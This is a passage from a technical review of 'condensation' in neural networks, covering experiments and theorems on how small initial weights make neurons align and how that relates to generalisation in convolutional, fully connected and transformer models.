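Xu, Zhang and Zhou trained a tanh network with one convolutional layer of 32 3×3 kernels on MNIST, starting from weights of about 10⁻⁸. By the time the network reached 100 per cent training accuracy, the kernels had largely gathered in two opposite directions, and test accuracy was 97.62 per cent. Even a single kernel produces a whole filtered image for the next layer to classify, so condensation loses less information here than in a fully connected layer. The experiment had no run with larger initial weights, so it shows that a condensed network can predict well, but not that the small weights caused the condensation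 or helped the accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues, in their 2022 study of multiplicity, compared performance across initialisation scales. They took the convolutional part of ResNet-18, a standard image network with residual connections, and added fully connected layers with 1,024 neurons each. Only the added layers started with small weights, with a standard deviation of about 0.00003 in the first. Early in training on CIFAR-10, the neurons of the first added layer gathered along one line for tanh, sigmoid and softplus and along two for x tanh(x), as in two-layer networks. The tanh version performed about as well as one with a common initialisation, so condensation brought no clear benefit. This is a mild test, because the convolutional layers started at an ordinary scale and could learn useful features either way.

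The overview by Xu, Zhang and Zhou also examines a ResNet-18 trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The last convolutional layer condensed clearly, both in its weights and in its outputs on 512 images, while the first layer showed no pronounced condensation. Chance can't explain the blocks in the last layer's heatmaps, because each kernel in that layer has 4,608 weights and random vectors of that size almost never point in similar directions. But the overview examines only one such model, with no alternative training run, so the heatmaps don't show how initial scale affects condensation.

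### What is proved for convolutional and three-layer networks

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Initial Condensation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended the theory for smooth activations to networks with one convolutional layer. While the weights are tiny, a kernel w and its output weights a follow

dw/dt = Zᵀa

da/dt = Zw.

In a fully connected network, each neuron has one output weight, and Z is the vector v from the tanh equations. A convolutional kernel has a separate output weight for each position in the image, so Z has one row per position. The kernel therefore grows in several directions, at rates given by the singular values of Z, which measure how strongly Z stretches vectors in each direction. It turns towards the direction with the largest singular value, provided no other direction has the same value. If the second-largest value is half the largest,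 the component in the second direction has grown 100-fold by the time the component in the leading direction has grown 10,000-fold. A kernel that began halfway between the two directions is then within about 0.6° of the leading one.

According to the theorem, as the number of kernels M grows, nearly all of their combined length lies along this one direction early in training. The initial weights must shrink faster than 1/√M, the same condition as for fully connected networks. The theorem excludes ReLU. It also requires every pixel value to stay away from zero, so it doesn't cover raw MNIST images, whose backgrounds are black.

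On samples of 500 CIFAR-10 images, the leading direction gave nearly equal weight to all pixels within each colour channel, so the kernels start out as blurring filters. In a network with three convolutional layers, almost all the kernels had condensed while training accuracy was still below 20 per cent, and condensation was still clear when accuracy reached 100 per cent. ReLU kernels condensed too, although the theorem doesn't apply to them.

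*On the dynamics of three-layer neural networks* shows that in fully connected networks with two hidden layers, the weights grow very slowly early in training and then explosively, because the output is a product of three small numbers. In the leading-order equations, the weights reach infinity after a finite time proportional to 1/ε, where ε is their initial scale. Making the initial weights ten times smaller makes this early phase ten times longer, whereas in two-layer networks with tanh or ReLU it adds only a fixed amount of time. The real network starts to fit the data before the weights would reach infinity, and the equations then stop applying.

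The first layer's weights grow only along v, so a neuron aligns with that line if its component along v keeps growing. The paper proves that this happens for every neuron once the weights satisfy a "final stage condition", which roughly means that all the neurons reinforce one another's growth. In an experiment with 200 tanh neurons in each hidden layer, training appeared to reach this condition towards the end of a long plateau, but no theorem guarantees that it will.

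### Low rank and shared directions

The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions its neurons' weight vectors span. Experimenters often use the stable rank, a smoother version that gives little weight to small singular values. It equals the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value.

Stable rank alone doesn't show whether a network has condensed. If 100 neurons have weight vectors of equal length and form two tight, equally sized groups at a right angle, the stable rank is 2. It is also 2 if the vectors spread evenly over every angle in a single plane, without forming groups. Twenty tight, equally sized groups at right angles to one another have a stable rank of 20, yet that network is condensed. Xu, Lin and colleagues likewise caution that rank alone doesn't describe the alignment of individual neurons.

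The distinction between low rank and condensation matters most for neurons with an activation function. A hundred ReLU neurons whose weight vectors are spread over a plane can bend the output in a hundred places, so low rank doesn't make them equivalent to two neurons. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or numbers, and computes a query vector and a key vector for each. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. The neurons that compute queries have no activation function, so two of them can replace a query matrix of rank two even if the original neurons all point in different directions. Condensation is therefore only one way for a query matrix to be simple.

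### Combining known functions in new ways

*Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether transformers learn rules or memorise cases. Each input contains a number followed by two symbols, and each symbol stands for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 or subtracting 8. The network has to apply both operations to that number and ignore the other numbers in the sequence. For example, 23 followed by the symbols for adding 5 and adding 1 gives 29.

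The four functions form 16 ordered pairs. The researchers trained on 14 and held out the two that combine subtracting 2 with subtracting 8. The correct answer for both is x − 10, and no training pair changes a number by that amount. A network that has only memorised the total change for each pair will therefore fail on them.

They set the initial standard deviation to d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the layer. With 400 inputs, γ = 0.2 gives about 0.3, γ = 0.5 gives 0.05, which is close to common practice, and γ = 0.8 gives about 0.008. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model design, over a range of initialisation scales with weight decay fixed at 0.01. With the largest initial weights, the network failed even when a familiar pair acted on new numbers. With smaller initial weights, it handled the familiar pairs but not the held-out ones. As the initial weights shrank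 further, it went from treating the two held-out orders as unrelated to giving both the same wrong answer. It solved the held-out pairs only when the initial weights were smaller still.

Heatmaps of the first layer's query weights showed no significant condensation at γ = 0.2, mild condensation at 0.5 and a few distinct groups at 0.8. Since weight decay stayed the same, this is evidence that the initial scale affects both condensation and generalisation, but not that one causes the other. Small initial weights also led to token vectors that arranged the numbers in regular steps of 3 and 4. The difference between any two of the four functions can be built by adding 3s and 4s, so this arrangement might help the network generalise even without condensation. Separately, the researchers varied both initial scale and weight decay and found that the stable rank of the query matrix fell as generalisation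 improved.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used an earlier version of the test in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*. They deliberately gave one of the two orders the wrong label, x − 6, during training and held out the other. Networks with larger initial weights tended to answer x − 6 for the held-out order, while those with smaller ones tended to answer x − 10. For each type of answer, the researchers reported the best result from nine learning rates, so the figures show what is achievable at each scale rather than how a typical run behaves.

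The 2024 paper also compared networks on SCAN and COGS, which test whether a model can interpret new combinations of familiar words. Networks with small initial weights and strong weight decay did better than those with large initial weights and weak decay. On COGS, both groups exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence after 20,000 training examples, but still differed clearly on new kinds. Initial scale and weight decay changed together, so these results don't isolate the effect of initial scale.

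Xu, Lin and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer twice on the 14 pairs, changing only the weight decay coefficient, from 0 to 0.8. Both runs started from the same weights, at close to the usual scale. With decay, the query and key weights shrank, their neurons formed groups in both layers, and accuracy on the held-out pairs was substantially higher. This agrees with the effect of weight decay in two-layer ReLU networks. But they ran each setting only once, and decay acted on every weight in the network, so the better accuracy may not come from the condensation.

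An independent study suggests that a smaller initial scale is not always better. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, used eight functions, each a random rearrangement of 16 symbols, and held out about 30 per cent of the pairs. Without weight decay, accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed between 13 and 17 per cent at every initial scale. With a suitable amount of decay, moderate scales did best. All 12 runs at 1.1 times a standard scale reached at least 84 per cent, but only 8 of 12 runs at half that standard scale passed 50 per cent. Applying decay only during the first quarter of training left accuracy at about 15 per cent, while applying it only during a later quarter could match decay throughout.

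Ali's "condensation index" measures rank using the singular values of another attention matrix. It didn't rise or fall steadily with accuracy. The study therefore challenges the claim that networks with smaller initial weights always generalise better, but it doesn't test whether networks with more closely aligned neurons generalise better.

### Small initial weights in language models

In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested small initialisation in ordinary language-model training. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens, comparing γ = 0.5 with γ = 1. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, raising γ from 0.5 to 1 reduces the initial standard deviation of the weights from about 0.022 to 0.0005.

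Smaller initial weights lowered the validation loss at every model size, but the reduction shrank from about 0.05 for the smallest model to 0.003 for the largest. The researchers traced this shrinkage to two parts of the standard design. One is layer normalisation, which divides each token's vector by its typical size so that later layers receive inputs of a steady scale. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁵, to the average squared entry before taking the square root. At γ = 1 that average starts at about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, far below the constant, so the normalised vector has only about 15 per cent of its intended size. Reducing the constant to 10⁻¹² lowered the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 0.038 at γ = 1 but only 0.001 at γ = 0.5.

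The other obstacle is the attention sink, language models' tendency to give much of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is. Small initial weights made this worse. Hang and colleagues added gates that can reduce the output of each attention unit. With the smaller constant already in use, the gates lowered the loss by about 0.047 at γ = 1 and 0.004 at γ = 0.5.

With both changes, the gain from small initial weights persisted as the models grew. Hang and colleagues estimate that it was equivalent to a 79 per cent increase in model size. The table gives scores for the largest model, in per cent.

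| Benchmark | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 8.8 | 13.0 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Average of all eight benchmarks | 22.5 | 25.0 |

These are weak models, and guessing alone would score 25 per cent on MMLU, so the scores provide little evidence about much larger systems. The same two changes also restored the gain in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, at total sizes of about 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

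Making the initial weights even smaller raised the loss. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the vector it receives. Hang and colleagues calculate that the combined updates start at about d^(1−γ) times the size of the original vector, where d is now the number of entries in the vector. At γ = 1, the combined updates and the original vector are about the same size. For larger γ, the updates are so small that the network initially passes its input through almost unchanged.

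Hang and colleagues tracked the directions and rank of the weights during training. At γ = 1, heatmaps of the first layer's query matrix and one of its feedforward matrices showed clear blocks early on, which gradually weakened. The stable rank fell steeply and then rose. At γ = 0.5, no condensed phase appeared, and the stable rank started high and declined slowly. The heatmaps are direct evidence that a smaller initial scale causes early condensation in a language model. The later expansion resembles the growing number of groups in two-layer networks, and because of it, a heatmap of the finished model alone could miss most of the condensation.

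The researchers suggest that this path from simple to complex explains the better scores, because the model learns a few general rules before more detailed ones. This explanation fits the finding that the gains were largest on tokens of moderate to high difficulty, many of which a reader could infer from the context. However, small initial weights also change the normalisation, the attention pattern and the size of each layer's updates. No run kept the weights small while preventing condensation, so the study can't show how much of the improvement comes from neurons sharing directions.

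## Generalisation: what has been proved and measured

Condensation may improve prediction because, if the neurons' weights point in only a few directions, a few effective neurons can replace the whole hidden layer. The network then computes a simpler function than its width suggests. If the true function is also simple, the network should make smaller errors on new data than one that fits the same examples with a more complicated function. Each of these steps holds only under certain conditions.

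### Counting the effective parameters

A network of 1,000 neurons whose input is a single number has 3,000 weights, because each neuron has a slope, a bias and an output weight. If the neurons condense into three tight groups, three effective neurons with nine weights compute the same function. With ReLU, each effective neuron needs only an angle and a signed amplitude, so six numbers are enough. With 50 training examples, the full network has 60 weights per example, while the condensed ReLU network has about eight examples for each of its six numbers.

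Scattered neurons of low amplitude can raise this count substantially. If 20 such live neurons stay scattered, as some did when Xu, Lin and colleagues trained from small weights without weight decay, the exact count is 23 effective neurons, even if removing the 20 would hardly change the output.

### Shrinking a network by merging its neurons

Chen and Xu (2024), in *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation*, tested the replacement on trained networks. Their method groups neurons whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. It merges each group into one neuron by the rule for effective neurons, keeping the input weight vector of the neuron with the largest number of close neighbours. For ReLU, the rule is exact only if all input weight vectors in the group have the same direction.

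In practice the directions only roughly agree. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.9 allows an angle of up to 26° between a neuron and the main one. At 26°, the neuron can give 44 per cent of its maximum response to an input at a right angle to the main neuron, and merging removes this response. Chen and Xu therefore trained each merged network further.

The experiments used two networks, both deeper than two layers. One has four hidden layers and predicts chemical changes in burning methane. The other is MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network designed for mobile devices, trained on CIFAR-10.

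| Network | Stage | Weights | Share of original | Result on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion | original | 6.80 million | 100% | loss 0.0228 |
| Combustion | first hidden layer merged twice | 3.40 million | 50% | loss 0.0145 |
| Combustion | second hidden layer merged too | 2.85 million | 42% | loss 0.0143 |
| CIFAR-10 | original | 2.24 million | 100% | accuracy 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | after one round of merging | 1.14 million | 51% | accuracy 88.0% |
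| CIFAR-10 | after all merging | 0.26 million | 12% | accuracy 83.2% |

The combustion loss fell partly because each merge came with another 5,000 training steps. Chen and Xu judge that the network after its first merge falls between the original after 5,000 steps and the original after 10,000. The final merged network simulated a turbulent flame almost exactly as the original did. A network of the same reduced size failed to converge on that task when trained directly. So width may help training find a solution that needs far fewer neurons.

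The last CIFAR-10 step is weak evidence of condensation because its threshold of 0.4 merges neurons up to 66° apart, which don't share a direction. The step removed more than 60 per cent of the remaining weights, and accuracy fell to 75.5 per cent before further training restored it. The 12 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects how well a pruned network recovers. The result after one round is more convincing because it used a threshold of about 0.88 and lost almost no accuracy. A comparison with deleting the same number of neurons at random, followed by equal training, would show how much these results depend on merging similar neurons. Xu, Zhang and Zhou also warn that merging can harm a network that has condensed only partly.

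### Why a small count is not a guarantee

A small effective network can still predict badly. Standard guarantees apply to a class of functions that someone fixes before seeing the data. In the simplest case, the class contains N functions and the error is the fraction of wrong answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training error and true error of every function in the class then differ by at most

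√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

With N = 1,000, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 7 percentage points.

Generalisation bounds for finite classes do not apply to the functions in the theorem of Maennel and colleagues. The theorem leaves finitely many functions for any given data set, but which functions these are depends on the training examples. The class would have to include the functions for every possible sample, which makes it infinite.

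Structural risk minimisation, a standard method, partly solves this. Before seeing the data, one lists the classes of networks with one neuron, two neurons, three neurons and so on, and assigns each class a share of the failure probability. If the trained network computes a function that needs only three neurons, the bound for three neurons applies with a small added term. This is consistent with the objection of Sterkenburg and colleagues, because the guarantee comes from the size of a class chosen in advance, not from the simplicity of one trained function. The function must also belong to the small class exactly, or provably almost exactly, which is hard to show when groups are loose or some neurons lie outside them. The method also cannot predict before training how many groups will form.

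Maennel and colleagues explain why no guarantee can cover every distribution of data. When n examples have inputs on a line, their limiting functions have at most 2n + 1 kinks. With 100 examples, a limiting function therefore has at most 201 kinks and can cross zero at most 202 times. If the true function is a sine wave with 406 full oscillations between 0 and 1, the limiting function does not change sign during most of the oscillations, and its mean squared error is at least 1/48 wherever the examples lie. A wide enough network could approximate the same wave as closely as one likes. The same argument applies to any number of examples if the wave oscillates fast enough.

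Joining points with straight lines fails in the same way, but works well for smooth functions. If the slope of the true function changes at a limited rate, the error between two neighbouring points is at most proportional to the square of the gap between them. Maennel and colleagues ask whether their network functions have a similar property, but they don't prove it. Straight-line interpolation can need about as many kinks, and therefore neurons, as there are data points, so good prediction doesn't require few neurons.

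### Few neurons and small weights

A function with few kinks can still be steep, so it may differ greatly from the target function between training points. Maennel and colleagues speculate that training avoids this because it starts from tiny weights and increases the total amplitude sparingly.

The evidence on weight size is mixed. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* describes networks trained on 32 orthogonal inputs with random targets, with results averaged over three runs at each width. When the initial weights were tiny, the total squared weight of the trained network approached the smallest possible value as width grew. With a version of He initialisation, the total kept rising with width.

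On data with correlated inputs, training from small weights can settle on one direction although two directions would fit the data with smaller weights. Bounds based on the number of directions and on weight size would therefore differ on which network is simpler. According to *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025), the number of directions or the rank is the better measure of simplicity, but the example doesn't show whether that measure also better predicts the error on new data.

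### How many examples could be enough

*Optimistic Estimate Uncovers the Potential of Nonlinear Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates how few examples could identify a target under the best conditions, instead of bounding the worst case. At a given setting of the weights, the derivative of the output with respect to each weight is a function of the input. The model rank is the number of linearly independent functions among these derivatives, which counts the different ways that small changes to the weights can alter the output. Many weight settings may compute the same target, and the target's optimistic sample size is the lowest model rank among them.

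Their simplest example is the model

f(x) = b + c x₁ + p q x₂.

The derivatives with respect to b, c, p and q are 1, x₁, q x₂ and p x₂. If p and q are both zero, only 1 and x₁ remain. Otherwise, three of the four derivatives are linearly independent. The target 1 + x₁ doesn't involve x₂, so the model can compute it with p = q = 0, and its optimistic sample size is two. Any target that involves x₂ needs three examples. The ordinary linear model b + c x₁ + s x₂ computes the same functions, but it needs three examples for every target.

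Small initial weights explain how training can succeed with two examples. The gradients for p and q are proportional to q and p respectively, as with a neuron's weights in the two layers. If p and q start tiny, b and c can fit the two examples before p and q grow. Zhang and colleagues found, averaging over 100 random starts, that two examples were enough for the targets 1, x₁ and 1 + x₁.

For a two-layer tanh network, the optimistic sample size is

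k(d + 1),

where k is the smallest number of neurons that can compute the target and d is the number of entries in each input weight vector. The width of the trained network doesn't appear. This is because neurons with identical input weights contribute the same d + 1 derivative functions, up to scale, so a condensed network has a low rank however many neurons it has. With a single input and a bias, d is 2 and three effective neurons give nine, the same as the count of weights above.

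The estimated number of examples needed depends on the architecture as well as the target. For a target generated by one 3 × 3 convolutional kernel from 28 × 28 pixel images, the estimate is 685 for a convolutional network and 530,660 for a fully connected one.

These numbers are lower limits on how many examples could be enough. The estimate assumes that training starts next to the best weight setting for the target, which requires knowing the target. Zhang and colleagues state that their theory doesn't guarantee success from a random start. One of their examples is a linear target with k non-zero coefficients out of d, fitted by a model that writes each coefficient as a difference of two squares. The optimistic sample size is k, while the existing theory of training from small weights requires on the order of k log d examples. With k = 5 and d = 10,000, that is 5 examples compared with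 some constant times 46.

In experiments, the number of examples needed to learn the target was often close to the estimate. Zhang and colleagues trained tanh networks of many widths on a target made of three tanh neurons with five inputs, for which the formula gives 21 examples if each neuron has a bias. They varied the training set from 1 to 63 examples, and the number needed for a near-zero test error stayed close to the estimate over a wide range of widths. They tuned the training settings carefully, so a typical run may need more examples. In their simpler models, a large initial variance raised the required number far above the estimate. The targets had no noise, and the networks could represent them exactly.

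### Larger networks that learn the right rule

The optimistic estimate implies that extra width needn't hurt, and Brutzkus and Globerson prove that it helps in one problem. They begin with the XOR function, whose inputs are pairs of 1s and −1s. The label is positive if the two numbers are equal and negative otherwise. Their network has k neurons with output weight 1 and k with output weight −1, and training changes only the input weights.

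Two neurons of each sign are enough to compute XOR, but training such a network usually fails. The positive inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are opposite, so each neuron with output weight 1 starts active on exactly one of them. Training turns the neuron towards that input, and it stays active there. Two such neurons cover both positive inputs with probability one half, and the same holds for the negative inputs. All four inputs are therefore covered with probability only one quarter. With more than 16 neurons of each sign, coverage is almost certain, and the neurons cluster around the four inputs during training.

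The training set here contains all four possible inputs, so the result is about fitting, not prediction. To study prediction, Brutzkus and Globerson use longer inputs made of many pairs. The label is positive if at least one pair is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The network applies each two-entry filter to every pair and keeps that filter's largest response.

Most training examples in this problem can be misleading. If a positive example contains all four kinds of pair, a network can classify it correctly by detecting (1, 1) alone, without learning that (−1, −1) also counts. A network with two filters of each sign trained only on such examples fits them perfectly but learns a wrong rule with probability at least about 69 per cent. With at least 120 filters of each sign, the network almost always learns the exact rule, because every pattern has some filters that start near it.

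Suppose that 98 per cent of the examples of each class contain every kind of pair allowed in that class. The large network then needs two examples, one from each class, to reach an error below 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The small network needs at least 129. More examples of the common kind don't help the small network, because they all produce the same responses in it, so it needs one of the rare informative ones. If the share falls to 92 per cent, the lower bound for the small network drops to 17, and at 70 per cent or below the theorem does not guarantee any difference between the two networks.

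Brutzkus and Globerson attribute the advantage to varied starting directions combined with clustering, which they say limits the network's effective capacity. The theorem supports the importance of the starting directions more strongly than that of clustering. The output depends only on which patterns the input contains, and there are just 15 possible sets of patterns, so even an infinitely wide network of this kind has limited capacity before any clustering. The comparison varies the width but keeps the initial weights small throughout, so it doesn't test whether starting with small weights gives better predictions than starting with large ones.

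Their MNIST experiment tests clustering more directly. They trained a convolutional network with 120 filters of 3 × 3 pixels on 6,000 images and sorted the filters into four clusters. Most filters lay much closer to a cluster centre than random filters did. They then built a network with four filters, set them to the cluster centres, and trained only the filter biases and the final layer. This network predicted better than a four-filter network trained from a random start and nearly as well as the original. Four directions therefore captured most of what the 120 filters had learned, although training a four-filter network from a random start didn't find equally good ones.

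### The W-shaped target and MNIST

In the run with a W-shaped target described earlier, the kinks of Maennel and colleagues' network settled at the bends of the true function, so the network recovered the function almost exactly, both at the training points and between them. The argument from effective neurons predicts this outcome for a simple target.

However, the condensed network is only slightly more accurate than simple interpolation. Joining the training points with straight lines also reproduces the W, except in the intervals that contain a bend. In such an interval, the largest possible error is a quarter of the change in slope times the gap between points. With closely spaced points and no noise, many methods would predict well. The run shows that a condensed network can find the right structure, but sparse or noisy points would be a better test of prediction.

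On MNIST, a harder test, Maennel and colleagues compared ordinary training of all the neurons with their greedy procedure, which imitates vanishing initial weights. They used 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 training images. The two methods reached similar accuracy on new images when there were many training images, but the greedy network was clearly worse when there were few.

The simpler network did less well relative to the more complicated one when data were scarce, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the argument. On that version, a network with fewer effective neurons should have its greatest advantage when data are scarce, because a complicated network then has the most room to go wrong.

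Maennel and colleagues also averaged the outputs of several greedy networks that together had as many neurons as the ordinary network. The average came closer to the accuracy of ordinary training. They suggest that gradient descent partly creates such an ensemble of small networks within a wide network, but say this needs more evidence. If they are right, some of the wide network's accuracy comes from neurons not condensing completely.

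The experiment compares small initial weights with an imitation of infinitely small ones, not with large ones. By default, the ordinary networks started from weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 divided by the number of inputs, or about 0.00001 for an MNIST image.

### Test error at different initial scales

Direct comparisons of initialisation scales give different results depending on the target, the noise and when training stops. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, study noisy targets that depend on a single direction in the input space. They keep every input weight vector at length 1 and vary only the initial size of the output weights. The network's output is the average of its neurons' contributions, so output weights of order √m put a network of width m in the linear regime, while those of order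 one give mean-field dynamics.

At the smaller scale, the network first learns the relevant direction, and its training and test errors fall together. It then changes slowly for a long period. After a time proportional to the width, the output weights grow to order √m and the network begins to fit the noise. The training error then goes to zero while the test error rises to the level of a fixed-feature model. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning". A wider network overfits later because its output weights have further to grow.

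At the larger scale, the network quickly learns little more than the best linear approximation to the target. Its input weights later turn a long way, but not towards the relevant direction, so the test error stays the same. The network with the smaller scale therefore predicts better if training stops in time, but it can lose this advantage if training continues until it fits every noisy label. The analysis uses an approximation from statistical physics that agreed well with simulations of networks with 200 inputs. Mean-field dynamics lie on the boundary of the condensed regime, so the result may not hold at scales below the mean-field one. In Boursier and Flammarion's least-squares theorem, the network is further inside this regime and never fits the noise.

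For some targets, scattered neurons generalise better even without noise. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini and Vanden-Eijnden (2022) seek to explain why fully connected networks classify images better in the linear regime than when they learn features, whereas modern image networks do better when they learn features. They propose that feature learning can concentrate the network on a few directions, which helps if the target depends only on a few directions but hurts if it is constant or varies smoothly along many others.

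The distance from the origin in two dimensions is a simple example. It is constant on any circle centred at the origin, and ReLU neurons pointing in evenly spread directions can reproduce it almost exactly. Four condensed groups along the axes produce |x₁| + |x₂| instead, which varies between 1 and 1.41 on the circle of radius 1. More training examples would reveal the error, but the network would need more groups to remove it. The margin theorem of Lyu and colleagues showed that condensation can also lead to a worse classifier when the data are linearly separable but not symmetric.

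### Separating condensation from initial scale

Small initial weights can improve prediction without condensation. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) analyses networks that give each input its own product of weights. When only a few inputs matter, smaller initial weights lead to better predictions but slower convergence. These networks have no groups of neurons that could turn towards a shared direction. Small initial weights instead favour solutions that use few inputs, which has a similar effect to condensation but through a different mechanism.

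Large initial weights can also hurt generalisation for a reason unrelated to the final directions. A randomly initialised network computes a random function, and training on a limited sample may not remove it between the training points. In Montanari and Urbani's formula for the linear regime, the test error contains a term proportional to the square of the initial output scale. This term comes from the part of the random function that early training doesn't remove. The paired neurons of Chizat, Oyallon and Bach avoid this problem, but most comparisons don't include such a control.

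The initial scale can determine whether a network fits its training data. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reports that, under one common setting, two deep image networks failed to fit the training images at large initial scales, while a shallower one fitted more than 99 per cent of them at every scale. A gap in test accuracy between runs at different scales could therefore simply reflect incomplete training. In language models, Hang and colleagues found that the benefit of small weights also depended on the normalisation and attention used.

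An experiment that isolates condensation has to vary the grouping of neurons and the initial scale separately. The four-point runs of Xu, Lin and colleagues, with and without weight decay, cover three of the four combinations. The missing case is a network that starts from small weights but whose neurons stay scattered. A penalty on the cosine similarity between high-amplitude neurons could produce it, if the penalty were strong enough to keep them scattered but weak enough to let the network fit the data.

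Each penalty might affect prediction apart from its effect on grouping, so each needs a control. Adding the similarity penalty to the scattered network with large initial weights should hardly change its grouping, so any change in test error would measure the penalty's side effects. Adding weight decay to the condensed network with small initial weights would similarly measure the side effects of decay. All the networks should start with zero output, use the same training examples and reach the same training loss. Researchers would also need to record the size of the final weights and repeat each condition over many random starts.

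A version that needs less computation starts from a trained condensed network, rotates the input weight vectors within each group apart by a chosen angle, and retrains only the output weights until the network fits the examples as well as before. Measuring the test error at several angles would show how much the tightness of the groups affects it when the initial scale and earlier training are identical.

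The full experiment would be more informative if it used two kinds of target, one that three ReLU neurons can compute and one that varies smoothly in every direction, such as the distance from the origin. If condensation affects prediction as the argument supposes, condensed networks should do better on the three-neuron target and worse on the smooth one, whatever their initial scale. If the test error instead depends on the initial scale for both targets, whether or not the weights condense, then condensation is a side effect of small initial weights and not the reason they help.
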